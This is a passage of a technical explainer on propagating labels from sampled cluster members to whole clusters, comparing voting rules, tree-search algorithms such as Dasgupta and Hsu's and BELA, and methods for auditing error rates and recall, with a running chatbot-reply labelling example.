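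Two raters who judged the same window usually agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 to 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement across all ten votes in a cluster was lower, with a Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, of 0.60 to 0.63. Most of the disagreement therefore arose because windows in the same cluster showed different activities. The raters judged the windows that the model had assigned most confidently, so the rest of the cluster may well have been more mixed.

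The vote was unanimous in 18 of the 60 clusters, but in eight the winning label had only three or four of the ten votes, and every member of those clusters still received it. Much of this disagreement was about detail, such as whether someone was moving near the medicine cabinet or just in the kitchen. When the researchers merged specific labels into broader ones, seven of the eight clusters had at least half of the votes for one label, and agreement across clusters rose to between 0.76 and 0.81. A broader label is therefore a reasonable alternative to discarding a cluster, provided the classifier doesn't need the finer distinction.

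Karpekov and colleagues also report F1 scores of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three homes. An F1 score is high only if most items given a label are labelled correctly and most items that should have that label get it. For these scores, they gave each cluster its most common label in the dataset's existing annotations rather than using the raters' labels. The scores therefore measure how well the clusters can match the existing annotations when the majority label is known, not how well that label can be identified from five central windows.

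*ALPHA* uses the same rule, with a language model as the annotator, to classify entries in a computer system's logs as normal or anomalous. GPT-4o labelled the m = 5 entries nearest the centre of each of 15 clusters, and every entry in the cluster took the majority label. This required 75 judgements for up to 5,000 entries. In most tests, fewer than five entries got a wrong label. The exception was a test with about 1,000 entries, where some clusters were noisier.

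Classifiers trained on 5,000 propagated labels did as well as classifiers trained on 5,000 human labels. On a test set with about 20% anomalies, one type of classifier had an F1 of 95.7% and another had 99.2%, each with either kind of label. The propagated labels required no human labelling of the training data, but people labelled a small validation set, which the researchers used to improve the model's instructions.

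These results are surprisingly good, given that GPT-4o labelled only 71 to 75% of individual entries correctly in early tests. If it is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right 90% of the time, so one or two of the 15 clusters, and with them probably hundreds of entries, should have had the wrong label. The improved instructions may explain the difference, or central entries may be easier than average. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Central entries are similar, so a model that mislabels one will probably mislabel the others, and voting can't correct that.

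Almost all the entries in each cluster had the same label, so propagating the true label of the single most central entry worked about as well as the vote. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of entries far from the centre, but accuracy was highest, at 99.9%, with no labels reversed. System logs repeat the same kinds of message many times, while chatbot replies vary much more.

### Rules that leave some clusters unlabelled

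A majority vote always produces a label, even if that label wins by a single vote. The alternative is to require a minimum share of the votes and leave the cluster unlabelled if no label reaches it. Suppose the company judges five random replies per cluster and propagates a label only if all five agree. About 13 of the 20 mixed clusters then stay unlabelled. Of the roughly 8,660 replies that get a label, about 130 (1.5%) get the wrong one, compared with 4.7% under a majority vote.

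However, the unlabelled clusters contain about 1,340 replies, including some 270 of the 900 unacceptable ones. Unless annotators return to those clusters, the classifier is trained on fewer of the difficult cases. Requiring unanimity also means that one mistaken judgement can leave a pure cluster unlabelled. If annotators make mistakes in 3% of their judgements, about the rate of the experts in Snapshot Serengeti, at least one of five judgements is wrong in 14% of the pure clusters. About 11 of the company's 80 pure clusters would then go unlabelled.

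With a larger sample, a project can tolerate some disagreement among the sampled members' labels. Hou and colleagues drew at least 101 random members per cluster and had a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each. If at least 85% of the answers were yes, or at most 15%, the algorithm assigned the majority answer to all the other members. Otherwise it regrouped the members or, as a last resort, had the model judge them one by one. In one film-review example, 99% of the reviews sampled from one cluster were positive, so the algorithm labelled the whole cluster positive. In another cluster 80.2% were positive, so the algorithm regrouped it.

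A large cluster that is 80% pure, much like the second one, would pass the 85% limit by chance about 12% of the time if 101 random members were judged. With only five members, all five must have the same label to pass, which happens 33% of the time. On the full set of 50,000 reviews, labelling four clusters with 404 judgements gave 93.1% accuracy, compared with 94.8% when the same model judged every review.

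Because the members are chosen at random, Hou and colleagues could also prove a limit on the errors. If a cluster passes, the share of members whose label differs from what the model would have answered is at most 15% plus a margin ε, with a probability that depends on the sample size. The guarantee is loose, and it doesn't account for the model's own mistakes. For a cluster of 14,608 reviews, a margin of 10 percentage points required about 190 judgements, which ensured with more than 99% probability that at most 25% of the labels differed from the model's answers.

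They also tested a vote in which sampled members count more the closer they are to the item being labelled. Members of one cluster can then get different labels, as in Nguyen and Smeulders's model. The weighted vote mostly made little difference, but it raised accuracy by about three percentage points on two of the twelve questions.

A minimum share does little to prevent rare labels from being missed. One question was whether a user profile contained a link to social media, and only 3.3% did. Clusters with few such profiles easily passed the 15% limit, so almost every profile was labelled as having no link. Accuracy was 97%, but F1 was only 0.06, compared with 0.63 when the model judged every profile. Lowering the limit to 1% raised F1 to 0.58, but the model then had to judge about half of the profiles individually.

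The company would have the same problem with 900 rude replies spread evenly over topic clusters, since clusters that are 91% acceptable would usually pass an 85% limit if the sample was large. For a rare label, the limit on the minority share has to be well below the label's share of the whole dataset, so many more clusters usually fail.

### When no cluster passes

A stricter rule can also leave a project with no labelled clusters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked clinical notes drafted by three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation or read its transcript and write the note. After review by a panel of language models, 618 errors remained. Clustering the descriptions of these errors produced 17 clusters and left 55 errors unassigned.

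Searches for a specific type of failure, such as omissions or invented facts, found most of the errors. The researchers planned to place a cluster in a category if at least 60% of its members had been found by searches for that category. No cluster met this threshold, as the highest agreement was 53% and the median was 30%.

As a fallback, they showed a language model the 20 members nearest each cluster's medoid. It placed 16 of the 17 clusters and abstained on the last, which was about a device that a clinician had mentioned and then retracted. Because the fallback used only central members, whereas the 60% rule counted every member, it could find a common theme in clusters that had failed the rule.

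As a result, a cluster's label can be wrong for some of its members. The model named the largest cluster "Allergy status and medication list omissions" and placed it under omissions, although 20 of its 111 members came from the search for fabricated facts. In one of these, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The clusters placed under omissions contain 180 errors in total, but when the researchers sorted all 618 errors individually, they counted 143 omissions and could not classify 41.

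The clusters could still have been useful despite the low agreement. Two searches could find the same error and give it different categories, which would lower agreement even if the cluster were coherent. Fox and colleagues describe the clusters as groups of similar clinical situations, and they used them to organise their findings rather than to train a classifier. Copying the categories onto individual errors as training labels would have meant ignoring the warning from the 60% rule.

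### What to ask the annotator

When annotators judge representatives one at a time, the question should be about the item alone, for example "Is this reply acceptable?" Karpekov and colleagues shuffled the windows from different clusters, which makes one answer less likely to influence the next. Annotators then don't need to think about clusters, and the project team decides from the counts of their answers whether to propagate a label. An "Other" or "cannot tell" answer is still useful for unclear items, but it doesn't identify mixed clusters, because replies that are each easy to judge can still have different labels.

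The wording of the question matters more when annotators see the whole cluster. For BIOMEDICA, annotators described what most of the images in a cluster had in common, which they could do even if 40% of the images showed something else. To find pure clusters, a project should first ask annotators whether nearly all the members deserve the same label, with "nearly all" defined as a percentage, and then ask for the label.

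Overlapping labels are hard to assign one cluster at a time. *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding* (2026) reports low accuracy when a language model chose a category for each cluster separately. The model might label a cluster of statistics papers "mathematics" because it wasn't shown the mathematics papers in other clusters. The paper's method instead estimates how well every cluster fits every category, then chooses the combination with the best total, using each category once. This doesn't work if several clusters share a label, as the company's do, but annotators can still compare a cluster with its neighbours before they decide.

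*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gives a language model the texts nearest a cluster's centre, along with counterexamples from neighbouring clusters, and has it write a title, a description and criteria for what belongs and what doesn't. To test the descriptions, the model then matched new texts to one of 64 clusters. It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. Many of the descriptions were evidently too imprecise to separate similar clusters, although confusing clusters that have the same label would do no harm.

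Whatever question they are asked, annotators who see a whole cluster need to be able to answer "mixed, do not label". Without that option, they have to pick one label even for a cluster of 100 replies in which 50 are acceptable and 50 are unacceptable. Either label is wrong for 50 replies, and nothing in the training data shows that the annotator had doubts. In *Weakly Supervised Active Learning with Cluster Annotation* (2018), experts look at images from a cluster and leave it unlabelled unless most of them belong to one class. Looking at a mixed cluster still takes time, so a project should count it as a judgement, but the answer shows that the cluster needs to be split or labelled item by item.

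## Splitting mixed clusters while the budget lasts

When annotators find a mixed cluster, they can label its members one by one, or divide it into smaller clusters and judge those. Labelling every member leaves no propagation errors in the cluster, but takes one judgement per member. Dividing the cluster takes fewer judgements if the new clusters are purer. Nobody knows in advance whether they will be, so most methods alternate between judging and dividing until the budget runs out.

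### Labelling mixed clusters item by item

The chatbot company could keep the strict rule of propagating a label only if five random replies from a cluster agree, and have annotators judge the other 95 replies in each cluster where the five disagree. The first round takes 500 judgements. Judging the remaining replies in the 13 or 14 mixed clusters that fail the rule takes about 1,280 more, for a total of about 1,780, or 18% of full manual labelling.

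About 130 wrong labels remain, or 1.3% of the data, all in mixed clusters that looked pure. The company would miss about 15% of its 900 unacceptable replies, compared with 44% if every cluster took its majority label.

| Procedure | Judgements | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five per cluster | 500 | 4.7% |
| Five per cluster, then every reply where they disagree | 1,780 | 1.3% |
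| Ten per cluster, then every reply where they disagree | 2,600 | 0.4% |
| Full manual labelling | 10,000 | 0% |

Labelling the rest of the mixed clusters by hand removes one error for roughly every four extra judgements. Judging ten replies instead of five in the first round removes one error for about every nine, because most of the extra judgements only confirm that a cluster is pure.

The figures in the table are for annotators who make no mistakes. With an error rate of 3%, about 11 pure clusters would fail because of an annotator's mistake, and finishing them would take more than 1,000 judgements and correct almost nothing. Having a second annotator check the replies that broke the agreement would take only about 30 judgements over all 100 clusters.

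Splitting the mixed clusters can save more judgements. Suppose the algorithm splits each one as in the earlier example, into 75 acceptable replies and a group of 25 that includes all 20 unacceptable ones. Annotators judge five more replies in the large group, find them all acceptable, and label every reply in the small group. This takes at most 30 judgements per cluster instead of 95, so the company needs about 900 judgements to reach the same 1.3% of wrong labels. But if the algorithm produces two halves that are each 80% acceptable, five new judgements in either half will again be unanimous about a third of the time. The company then gains nothing from the split and has more chances to mistake a mixed cluster for a pure one.

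### Searching a tree of clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, developed an algorithm that chooses both which clusters to divide and where to spend the next judgement. It works on the tree that hierarchical clustering produces:

1. Build the tree. Each branching point, or node, stands for the cluster of all the items below it. The top node contains the whole dataset.
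2. Start with the top node as the only cluster.
3. Draw items at random from the current clusters and have annotators judge them.
4. For every node, estimate the share of each label, with a confidence interval.
5. Check which labels are admissible for the node, meaning that the judgements so far give them enough support.
6. Replace a cluster with smaller ones from further down the tree if this lowers the estimated number of wrong labels.
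7. Return to step 3, drawing more items from clusters that look impure. When the budget runs out, give every item its cluster's label.

Each judgement counts towards more than one cluster. A reply drawn at random from the whole dataset is also a random draw from each smaller cluster that contains it, so the algorithm updates the counts at every node on the path down to that reply. When the algorithm later splits a cluster, it already has some judgements for the parts.

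The confidence interval is the observed share p plus or minus a margin Δ. With n judgements in the node, a simple version of the margin is

Δ ≈ 1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n)

A label l is admissible if, for every other label l′,

1 − (lower limit for l) < β × (1 − (upper limit for l′))

The left side is the largest share of errors that label l could plausibly cause. The right side is β times the smallest share that l′ could plausibly cause. Dasgupta and Hsu used β = 2, so an admissible label causes at most twice as many errors as any alternative. With only two labels, the rule simplifies to requiring that the lower limit on l's share of the cluster be above one third. This weak requirement is meant to stop the algorithm from going far down the tree based on a few judgements.

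The algorithm chooses between a cluster and its parts by comparing their estimated errors. If a label is admissible, its estimated error is the share of judged items with a different label. Otherwise, its estimated error is 100%, as if it were wrong for every item in the cluster. Suppose the tree divides one of the company's mixed clusters into the groups of 75 and 25, and annotators have judged four replies in the large group acceptable and one in the small group unacceptable. Labelling the whole cluster acceptable has an estimated error of one in five, or 20%. The large group has an estimated error of 0, but one judgement is too few to make any label admissible for the small group, so its estimated error is 100%. The average for the two groups, weighted by size, is 25%, so the algorithm keeps the cluster whole.

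After 20 judgements, annotators might have seen 15 acceptable replies in the large group, and four unacceptable and one acceptable in the small one. "Unacceptable" is now admissible for the small group, with an estimated error of 20%. The weighted error of the two groups is 0.25 × 20% = 5%, compared with 20% for the whole cluster, so the algorithm splits the cluster. All 20 judgements count towards the new clusters.

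The algorithm then draws from each cluster with a probability proportional to its size times the upper limit of its error rate. If annotators have judged 20 replies in a cluster of 100 and all were acceptable, the upper limit is 5%. If only 16 of 20 were acceptable in another cluster of the same size, its upper limit is about 34%, so the next judgement is about seven times as likely to go to the second cluster. The algorithm still checks the first cluster occasionally.

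Within a cluster, the draws are always random. Dasgupta and Hsu illustrate why with items on a line, where two large groups at the ends each hold 45% of the data and two small groups between them each hold 5%. A method that always picks the item nearest the classifier's current boundary to be judged can miss one of the small groups, however many items are judged. It then converges to a boundary with 5% error, although one with 2.5% error exists. Random draws would eventually reach the missed group.

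### How many judgements the search needs

Dasgupta and Hsu's first theorem compares the algorithm's result with any good set of clusters that the tree contains. Let Q be a division of the data into m clusters from the tree, and let ε(Q) be its share of wrong labels when each cluster takes its majority label. Choose an error tolerance η no smaller than ε(Q), and a small probability of failure δ. If the algorithm draws from clusters in proportion to their size, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

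share of wrong labels ≤ (β + 1) × ε(Q) + η

once the number of judgements reaches the order of

(β + 1)/(β − 1) × (m/η) × log(2ᵈ × k × B × m / (η × δ))

Here k is the number of possible labels, B is the number of judgements between updates, and d is the depth in the tree of the deepest cluster in Q. "The order of" leaves out a constant factor.

If the tree contains m nearly pure clusters, about m judgements are enough to label the whole dataset almost correctly, ignoring the logarithm and the division by the error tolerance. Nobody has to know m or find the clusters beforehand. The number is plausible because the judgements needed to find a good candidate labelling grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about 4ᵐ ways to pick m clusters from a tree and kᵐ ways to label them, which gives about (4k)ᵐ candidates, and the logarithm of (4k)ᵐ is proportional to m.

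For the chatbot company, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Its 100 clusters have an error floor of 4%, so η has to be at least 4%, and with β = 2 the theorem allows up to 3 × 4% + 4% = 16% wrong labels. Labelling every reply acceptable would get only 9% wrong. Even if all 100 clusters were pure, a tolerance of 1% would make m/η equal to 10,000, which is the size of the dataset. However, the number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so with a million replies in the same 100 pure clusters, at similar depths in the tree, the number of judgements would stay about the same and the saving could be large.

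The theorem applies when draws are in proportion to cluster size. Drawing more from impure clusters can reduce the error much faster if the tree has large, pure clusters near the top. Dasgupta and Hsu analyse an ideal tree with two labels, in which every impure cluster divides into a pure half and an impure half. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is then inversely proportional to the square of the number of judgements rather than to the number itself, so halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many judgements instead of twice as many.

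### When a cluster cannot be improved

Adaptive sampling can also do worse than random sampling. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, clusters A and B each hold half the data. In A, 5% of the items have the minority label, and in B 50% do. The algorithm therefore draws ten times as many items from B. If every part of B were also evenly mixed, while A could be divided into pure clusters, random sampling would find those pure clusters sooner because it draws about equally from A and B.

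The company could face this with its replies about medication doses. Those clusters would look bad, attract most of the judgements and never improve.

The possible loss is limited. In the example, dividing A perfectly would lower the overall error only from 27.5% to 25%, because nearly all the errors are in B. More generally, Dasgupta and Hsu show that either the adaptive method draws from the clusters that can still improve at least half as often as random sampling would, or its current error is at most about twice that of the good division, plus sampling error. This guarantee limits the overall error rate, but a project may still waste much of its budget on B.

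Fifteen years later, Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, described the tree method as poorly suited to noisy data. They proposed a way to tell a region that is evenly mixed throughout from one that contains two clean parts. Their algorithm estimates the prevailing label in many overlapping neighbourhoods of different sizes. It concentrates judgements around items that lie both in a neighbourhood where one label clearly prevails and in another where the opposite label does, since a boundary probably runs nearby. It does not target any item where every neighbourhood is evenly mixed. For each targeted judgement, it also selects a random item from the whole dataset for judgement, because a small pocket with a different label could be anywhere.

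### Digits, newsgroups and the space shuttle

Dasgupta and Hsu tested their algorithm on three kinds of data. They built the trees with Ward's method, which at each step merges the two clusters that would add the least to the spread within clusters. After propagating the labels, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier only on judged items, chosen at random or by margin-based sampling, which picks the items closest to the classifier's current boundary.

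On 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, the tree contained a set of 50 clusters in which about 12% of the labels were wrong. The algorithm found a set this good with 400 judgements, or eight per cluster. At first, the resulting classifier made fewer errors than either alternative, but margin-based sampling overtook it after just over 2,000 judgements. By then, the remaining mixed clusters contained digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3, 5 and 8, and further judgements there improved the labels only slowly.

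The results of the text experiments depended heavily on the tree. The task was to tell apart the two groups in each of four pairs of internet newsgroups, with about 1,000 messages per group. Clusters based on raw word counts were poor. Adjusting for message length, giving more weight to distinctive words, or describing each message by its mixture of topics improved them. With the better trees, both the algorithm and margin-based sampling beat random sampling on all four pairs. No choice of judgements could have made up for a tree whose clusters did not reflect the difference between the groups. Modern embeddings would probably give better trees than any of these methods, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

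The third test is closer to the company's search for rare, unacceptable replies. The Shuttle dataset has 43,500 examples in seven classes, and the smallest class has only about six examples (0.014%). Random sampling needed more than 8,000 judgements on average to find an example of every class, while the tree algorithm needed 880. The algorithm used few judgements on large clusters that already looked pure, which left more for the rest of the data. The test measured only how soon the first example of each class turned up. Catching most members of a rare class would still require finding the others, some of which may be in clusters that look pure.

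### Accept, reject or split

For object outlines in photographs, *Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation* uses a simpler rule with fixed thresholds. It first trained a model on 1,000 fully annotated images. The model then drew more than 10 million object outlines, or masks, on a million unlabelled photographs and assigned each object to one of 80 categories. Many masks were bad, so annotators judged whether a mask was correct, meaning that it had an overlap of at least 75% with the object's true outline.

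The researchers built a separate tree of masks for each category and worked down from the top. Annotators judged 15 random masks in a cluster, and the share of correct ones determined what happened next:

| Share judged correct | Out of 15 masks | What happens to the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 13 to 15 | Accept all its masks |
| More than 15% but less than 85% | 3 to 12 | Split it and test both parts |
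| At most 15% | 0 to 2 | Discard all its masks |

The trees held far too many clusters to test them all. The model therefore gave each mask a quality score, and the algorithm tested the clusters with the highest average scores first. It split clusters with an average below 0.7 without testing them, because hardly any would have passed. The score was a good guide to the quality of clusters, though not of individual masks. In a simulation, the procedure collected 15,628 masks with an average overlap of 0.83. Selecting masks by the model's confidence alone gave only 67 masks of that quality.

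In the main experiment, annotators answered 191,929 questions, averaging 1.4 seconds each. They accepted 730 clusters containing 993,677 masks, or about 1,360 masks per cluster. At 15 questions per cluster, they must have tested nearly 13,000 clusters, so most questions went to clusters that the algorithm then split or discarded.

The checking took 73 hours, and the whole project, including the hand-drawn outlines for the first 1,000 images, took 290. Drawing a million outlines by hand would take an estimated 22,000 hours, hence the reported 76-fold saving. An expert redrew a sample of the objects, and the accepted masks overlapped with the expert's outlines by 81.4% on average. Hand-annotated collections reach about 78% to 86%, but the comparison is rough because the objects and scenes differ.

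The accepted masks covered only 9.7% of the objects in the photographs, partly because the researchers stopped before they had searched the trees completely. Difficult objects are probably over-represented among the missing 90%, since their masks are less likely to form a cluster that passes. A model can also learn to treat objects without masks as background, so the researchers had to change the training procedure to prevent this. Even so, a model trained on the new masks scored 12.7% on a standard measure of detection quality, compared with 9.6% when the same 73 hours went into drawing more outlines by hand and 8.1% with the original 1,000 images alone.

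Fifteen judgements give only a rough estimate of a cluster's quality. A cluster in which 80% of the masks are correct should be split, but about 40% of the time at least 13 of the 15 sampled masks will be correct and the cluster will pass. Each split also creates two new clusters that could pass by luck, so the risk grows as the algorithm moves down the tree. The researchers chose 15 because, in a simulation, it was the smallest sample that kept the average overlap at 0.85 or more. With unlimited judgements per cluster, the average overlap would have been 0.89.

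Larger samples are practical when a language model makes the judgements, as in the method of Hou and colleagues, which also regroups clusters that fail its test. The recent method *ALPHA* propagates labels directly after the majority vote, without regrouping, so a mixed cluster stays mixed. *A signal separation view of classification* (2025) finds clusters hierarchically and requests labels for points in the densest part of each. These points are weak evidence of a cluster's purity, for the same reason that central representatives are.

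### Other ways to choose where to cut the tree

Both tree searches described so far use judgements of single items to find out where to split. Wigness, Draper and Beveridge (2015), in *Efficient Label Collection for Unlabeled Image Datasets*, chose clusters from the shape of the data before anyone had judged anything. They computed the direction in which the members of each cluster vary most and measured how far it turns between a cluster and the larger cluster that contains it:

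Δ(c) = 1 − |cos(angle between the directions of c and its parent)|

A large turn suggests that the split has separated different kinds of image. They kept a cluster if its turn was larger than those of its parent and both of its parts, and showed annotators the clusters with the largest turns first. An annotator saw the whole cluster and either named it or marked it as irrelevant, for example if it mixed coasts and highways because both have a visible horizon. All smaller clusters inside a named cluster took the same name, so annotators didn't have to look at them again. If a cluster was marked as irrelevant, annotators might see its parts later.

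On photographs of 13 kinds of scene, this produced a classifier almost as accurate as one trained on fully labelled data, with a tenth as many labelling actions. Simulated annotators named a group whenever more than half of its images belonged to one class. Another method, which labelled only perfectly pure groups, eventually did slightly better but took about three times the effort. When Wigness and colleagues showed the largest groups first instead, many early groups were too broad to name, and label accuracy was lower later on.

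They also tried the method on 5,951 image segments from a small robot at a military training site. One person labelled them in under 45 minutes, less than half a second per segment, and the classifier learned eight kinds of terrain and object. The segments had no true labels, so this test shows the method's speed but not its accuracy. The method also leaves some images unlabelled, because some branches of the tree may have no large turn.

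If a project hasn't settled its categories yet, annotators can compare items instead of naming them. In *Flattening a Hierarchical Clustering through Active Learning*, Vitale, Rajagopalan and Gentile (2019) study questions of the form "Are these two items similar?" To test a cluster in the tree, annotators compare one item from each of its two parts. If the items are similar, the cluster stays whole. If not, the algorithm splits it and tests each part. Recovering K true clusters takes at most 2K − 1 questions, of which K − 1 lead to a split and up to K confirm a cluster. The company would need up to 199 questions to recover 100 clusters, plus 100 judgements to label them. This works only if the tree contains the right clusters and every answer is correct. One wrong "yes" near the top could merge half the dataset. Vitale and colleagues also developed versions that are more robust to noisy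 answers.

### How strict the test should be

Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013) took a more cautious approach in *PLAL*. Their procedure labels a whole dataset from a limited number of judgements, so that any ordinary learning algorithm can then use it. They proved that this reduces the number of labels several common types of algorithm need, provided that nearby items rarely have different labels. *Hierarchical Label Queries with Data-Dependent Partitions* (2015) extended the theory to clusters formed from the data themselves, as they are in practice.

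PLAL propagates a label only if every sampled item in the cluster has it. According to *Bounded Expectation of Label Assignment* (Herbst and Huang, 2019), each test requires between 40 and 150 judgements, with more for clusters higher up the tree. With 40 judgements, a cluster that is 80% pure has almost no chance of passing, and one that is 95% pure passes only 13% of the time.

If the chatbot company judged 40 replies in each of its 100 clusters and then finished the mixed ones by hand, it would need about 5,200 judgements. That is almost three times as many as with samples of five, but hardly any wrong labels would remain. The unanimity rule is also very sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If 3% of judgements are wrong, all 40 judgements agree in only about 30% of pure clusters, and the procedure would keep dividing the other 70% unnecessarily. Unanimity therefore suits projects with very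 reliable annotators or a second check on each dissenting judgement.

### Splits that learn from the labels

A tree built before labelling can split clusters by a property unrelated to the label. If it splits by topic and the label concerns tone, going further down produces narrower topics, each with the same mix of polite and rude replies. Herbst and Huang's method, BELA, therefore splits a cluster with a classifier trained on the labels collected there so far. This classifier can pick up a difference in tone that clustering missed, as long as the embedding captures some of it.

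A split can look better than it is. With only a few labelled replies, a classifier may separate them perfectly by an accidental feature, and measuring purity on the same replies would then make both parts appear pure. BELA avoids this by randomly assigning each new judgement to one of two sets, one for training the splitting classifier and the other for measuring purity. After a split, the algorithm no longer uses the training set to evaluate the new clusters. If it later draws one of those replies again, it looks up the label without using any of the budget.

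At each step, BELA either requests one more judgement in some cluster or splits a cluster. It picks the action that most increases a cautious estimate of the number of correct labels. For a cluster of N items, of which annotators have judged L, the estimated share of correct labels is

(1/N) × [L + (N − L) × (1 − δ(q)) × (p − q)]

Here p is the share of the majority label in the set that measures purity, q is a safety margin, and δ(q) is the probability that the margin fails, meaning that the true share is below p − q. The formula counts the judged items as correct and, if the margin fails, counts all the others as wrong. A wider margin fails less often but lowers p − q, so the algorithm uses the q that gives the highest estimate. Suppose annotators have judged 10 of 100 replies, p is 0.8, and a margin of 0.1 has a 20% chance of failing. The estimate is then (10 + 90 × 0.8 × 0.7)/100, or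 about 60%. Since the true accuracy is unknown, a project can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

On 60,000 MNIST digits, BELA had 90% of the labels right after annotators had judged about 45% of the images. PLAL needed 60% of the images, and Dasgupta and Hsu's algorithm needed 70%. BELA's own estimate of its accuracy reached 90% after annotators had judged half the images, while Dasgupta and Hsu's algorithm needed 75% of them and PLAL needed all of them. But with few judgements, the two older methods had more correct labels, because they could use the clusters in the data before they had any labels to learn from. Simple classifiers worked best for splitting clusters, probably because complex ones fitted the few available labels too closely.

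Tree methods can do better than these figures suggest. In Dasgupta and Hsu's own experiment, judging 4% of the digits was enough to find clusters with 88% correct labels. Herbst and Huang replaced Ward's method with repeated principal component analysis and k-means because the standard programs were too slow for 60,000 images, and this probably gave a much poorer tree. Their comparison therefore shows that learned splits can help when the tree is poor, but not that they beat a good tree. Even BELA would save a labelling project only a modest amount of work, since it took 27,000 judgements and still left 6,000 wrong labels. It makes sense to start with the best available clusters and train a splitting classifier only for those that remain mixed after one or two ordinary splits.

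## Checking the propagated labels

Nobody has looked at most of the items in a propagated data set, so its makers need to audit a sample to find out how many labels are wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that even among publications with human annotation, only 18% gave an error rate, with a median of 6%. The chatbot company's 4% would compare well with that median, even though almost half the unacceptable replies were lost.

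### Drawing and judging the sample

An audit has five steps:

1. Finish all splitting and correcting. If labels change after the audit, the team needs a new sample.
2. Draw items at random from the whole data set, so that each has the same chance.
3. Have annotators judge each item by itself, without seeing its propagated label or its cluster.
4. Compare the new labels with the propagated ones, and ask a second annotator to judge the items where they differ.
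5. Compute the error rate with an interval, overall and for each label.

The team has to draw single items because errors come in groups. Suppose the company audited four whole clusters of 100 replies each. About 40% of the time, all four would be pure and the audit would find no errors. If one was mixed, it would find an error rate of 5%, and if two were, 10%. Drawing 400 single replies avoids this, since they would come from nearly all the clusters. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) give similar advice in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* for other data with grouped errors, such as drawing whole images rather than single outlined objects.

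Annotators who see an existing label tend to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. When annotators worked unaided, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the same quotes. When they saw GPT-4's picks as suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't save time. The themes were open to interpretation and the annotators weren't experts, so the effect may be weaker for clear-cut labels, but hiding the label takes no extra work.

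Language models need the same precaution. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested models on human-labelled industry data. Including an earlier label in the metadata prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label shown.

The second annotator in step 4 matters because auditors make mistakes too. If they mislabel 3% of replies, they will disagree with about 6.8% of the company's propagated labels, even though only 4% are wrong. In a sample of 400, that means about 27 disagreements, of which 11 or 12 are the auditors' own mistakes. Judging those 27 replies again takes little work and removes most of the distortion from the estimated error rate.

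### Error rates and their intervals

Suppose the company audits 400 replies and finds 16 wrong labels, an error rate of 4%. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p as the observed rate and n as the sample size, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 4% plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Klie and colleagues strongly advise against using the formula for label errors because it is unreliable near 0%, where a good data set's error rate should be. They recommend Clopper and Pearson's exact interval from 1934, which runs from 2.3% to 6.4% for 16 errors in 400. The limits are set so that a sample of this size would have a 2.5% chance of containing 16 or more errors if the true error rate were 2.3%, and the same chance of containing 16 or fewer if it were 6.4%.

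When an audit finds no errors, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, which understates the uncertainty. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁶⁰), so a clean sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if n random items contain no errors, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong therefore takes about 300 items, all correct.

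To narrow the margin from 2 points to 1, the company would need about 1,300 judgements instead of 400. Even the audit of 400 takes four times as many judgements as labelling one representative in each of its 100 clusters. But the number needed for a given margin hardly grows with the size of the data set, so 400 judgements would give nearly the same margin for a million replies.

These intervals assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance. If the team checks the result after every 50 judgements and stops once the error rate looks low enough, the interval will be too optimistic more often than the stated 5%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The paper tests them on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where experts had checked the species labels. The new method typically needed 603 expert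 reviews to reach a margin of 2 points, while an earlier method with the same guarantee needed 4,021.

A team that only wants to know whether the labels are good enough can use acceptance sampling, which factories use to accept or reject batches of goods. In the sequential version, annotators judge one item at a time and stop as soon as the error count is clearly low or high. Klie and colleagues tried this on a collection of news sentences, of which 6.4% had label errors. With a strict plan meant to reject error rates above 3%, they needed 92 judgements on average to reach a decision. Estimating the error rate to within 1 percentage point would have taken at least 803. The saving is smaller when the true rate is close to the limit, and the result doesn't show which labels are wrong.

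### How 96% accuracy hides a lost category

Comparing the true labels with the propagated ones, category by category, shows where the company's 400 errors are:

| | Labelled acceptable | Labelled unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable (9,100) | 9,100 | 0 |
| Truly unacceptable (900) | 400 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, which here is 9,600 out of 10,000, or 96%. Recall is the share of a category's true members that have its label. For unacceptable replies, it is 500 out of 900, or 56%. Accuracy stays high despite this low recall because acceptable replies make up 91% of the data.

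The audit can also estimate recall, but much less precisely. A random sample of 400 contains about 36 unacceptable replies. If 20 of them have the right label, recall is 56%, with an exact interval from 38% to 72%. The company would know the accuracy of the labels to within about 2 points, but not whether a third of the unacceptable replies were mislabelled or well over half. It would need to judge about 1,100 randomly chosen replies to find 100 unacceptable ones.

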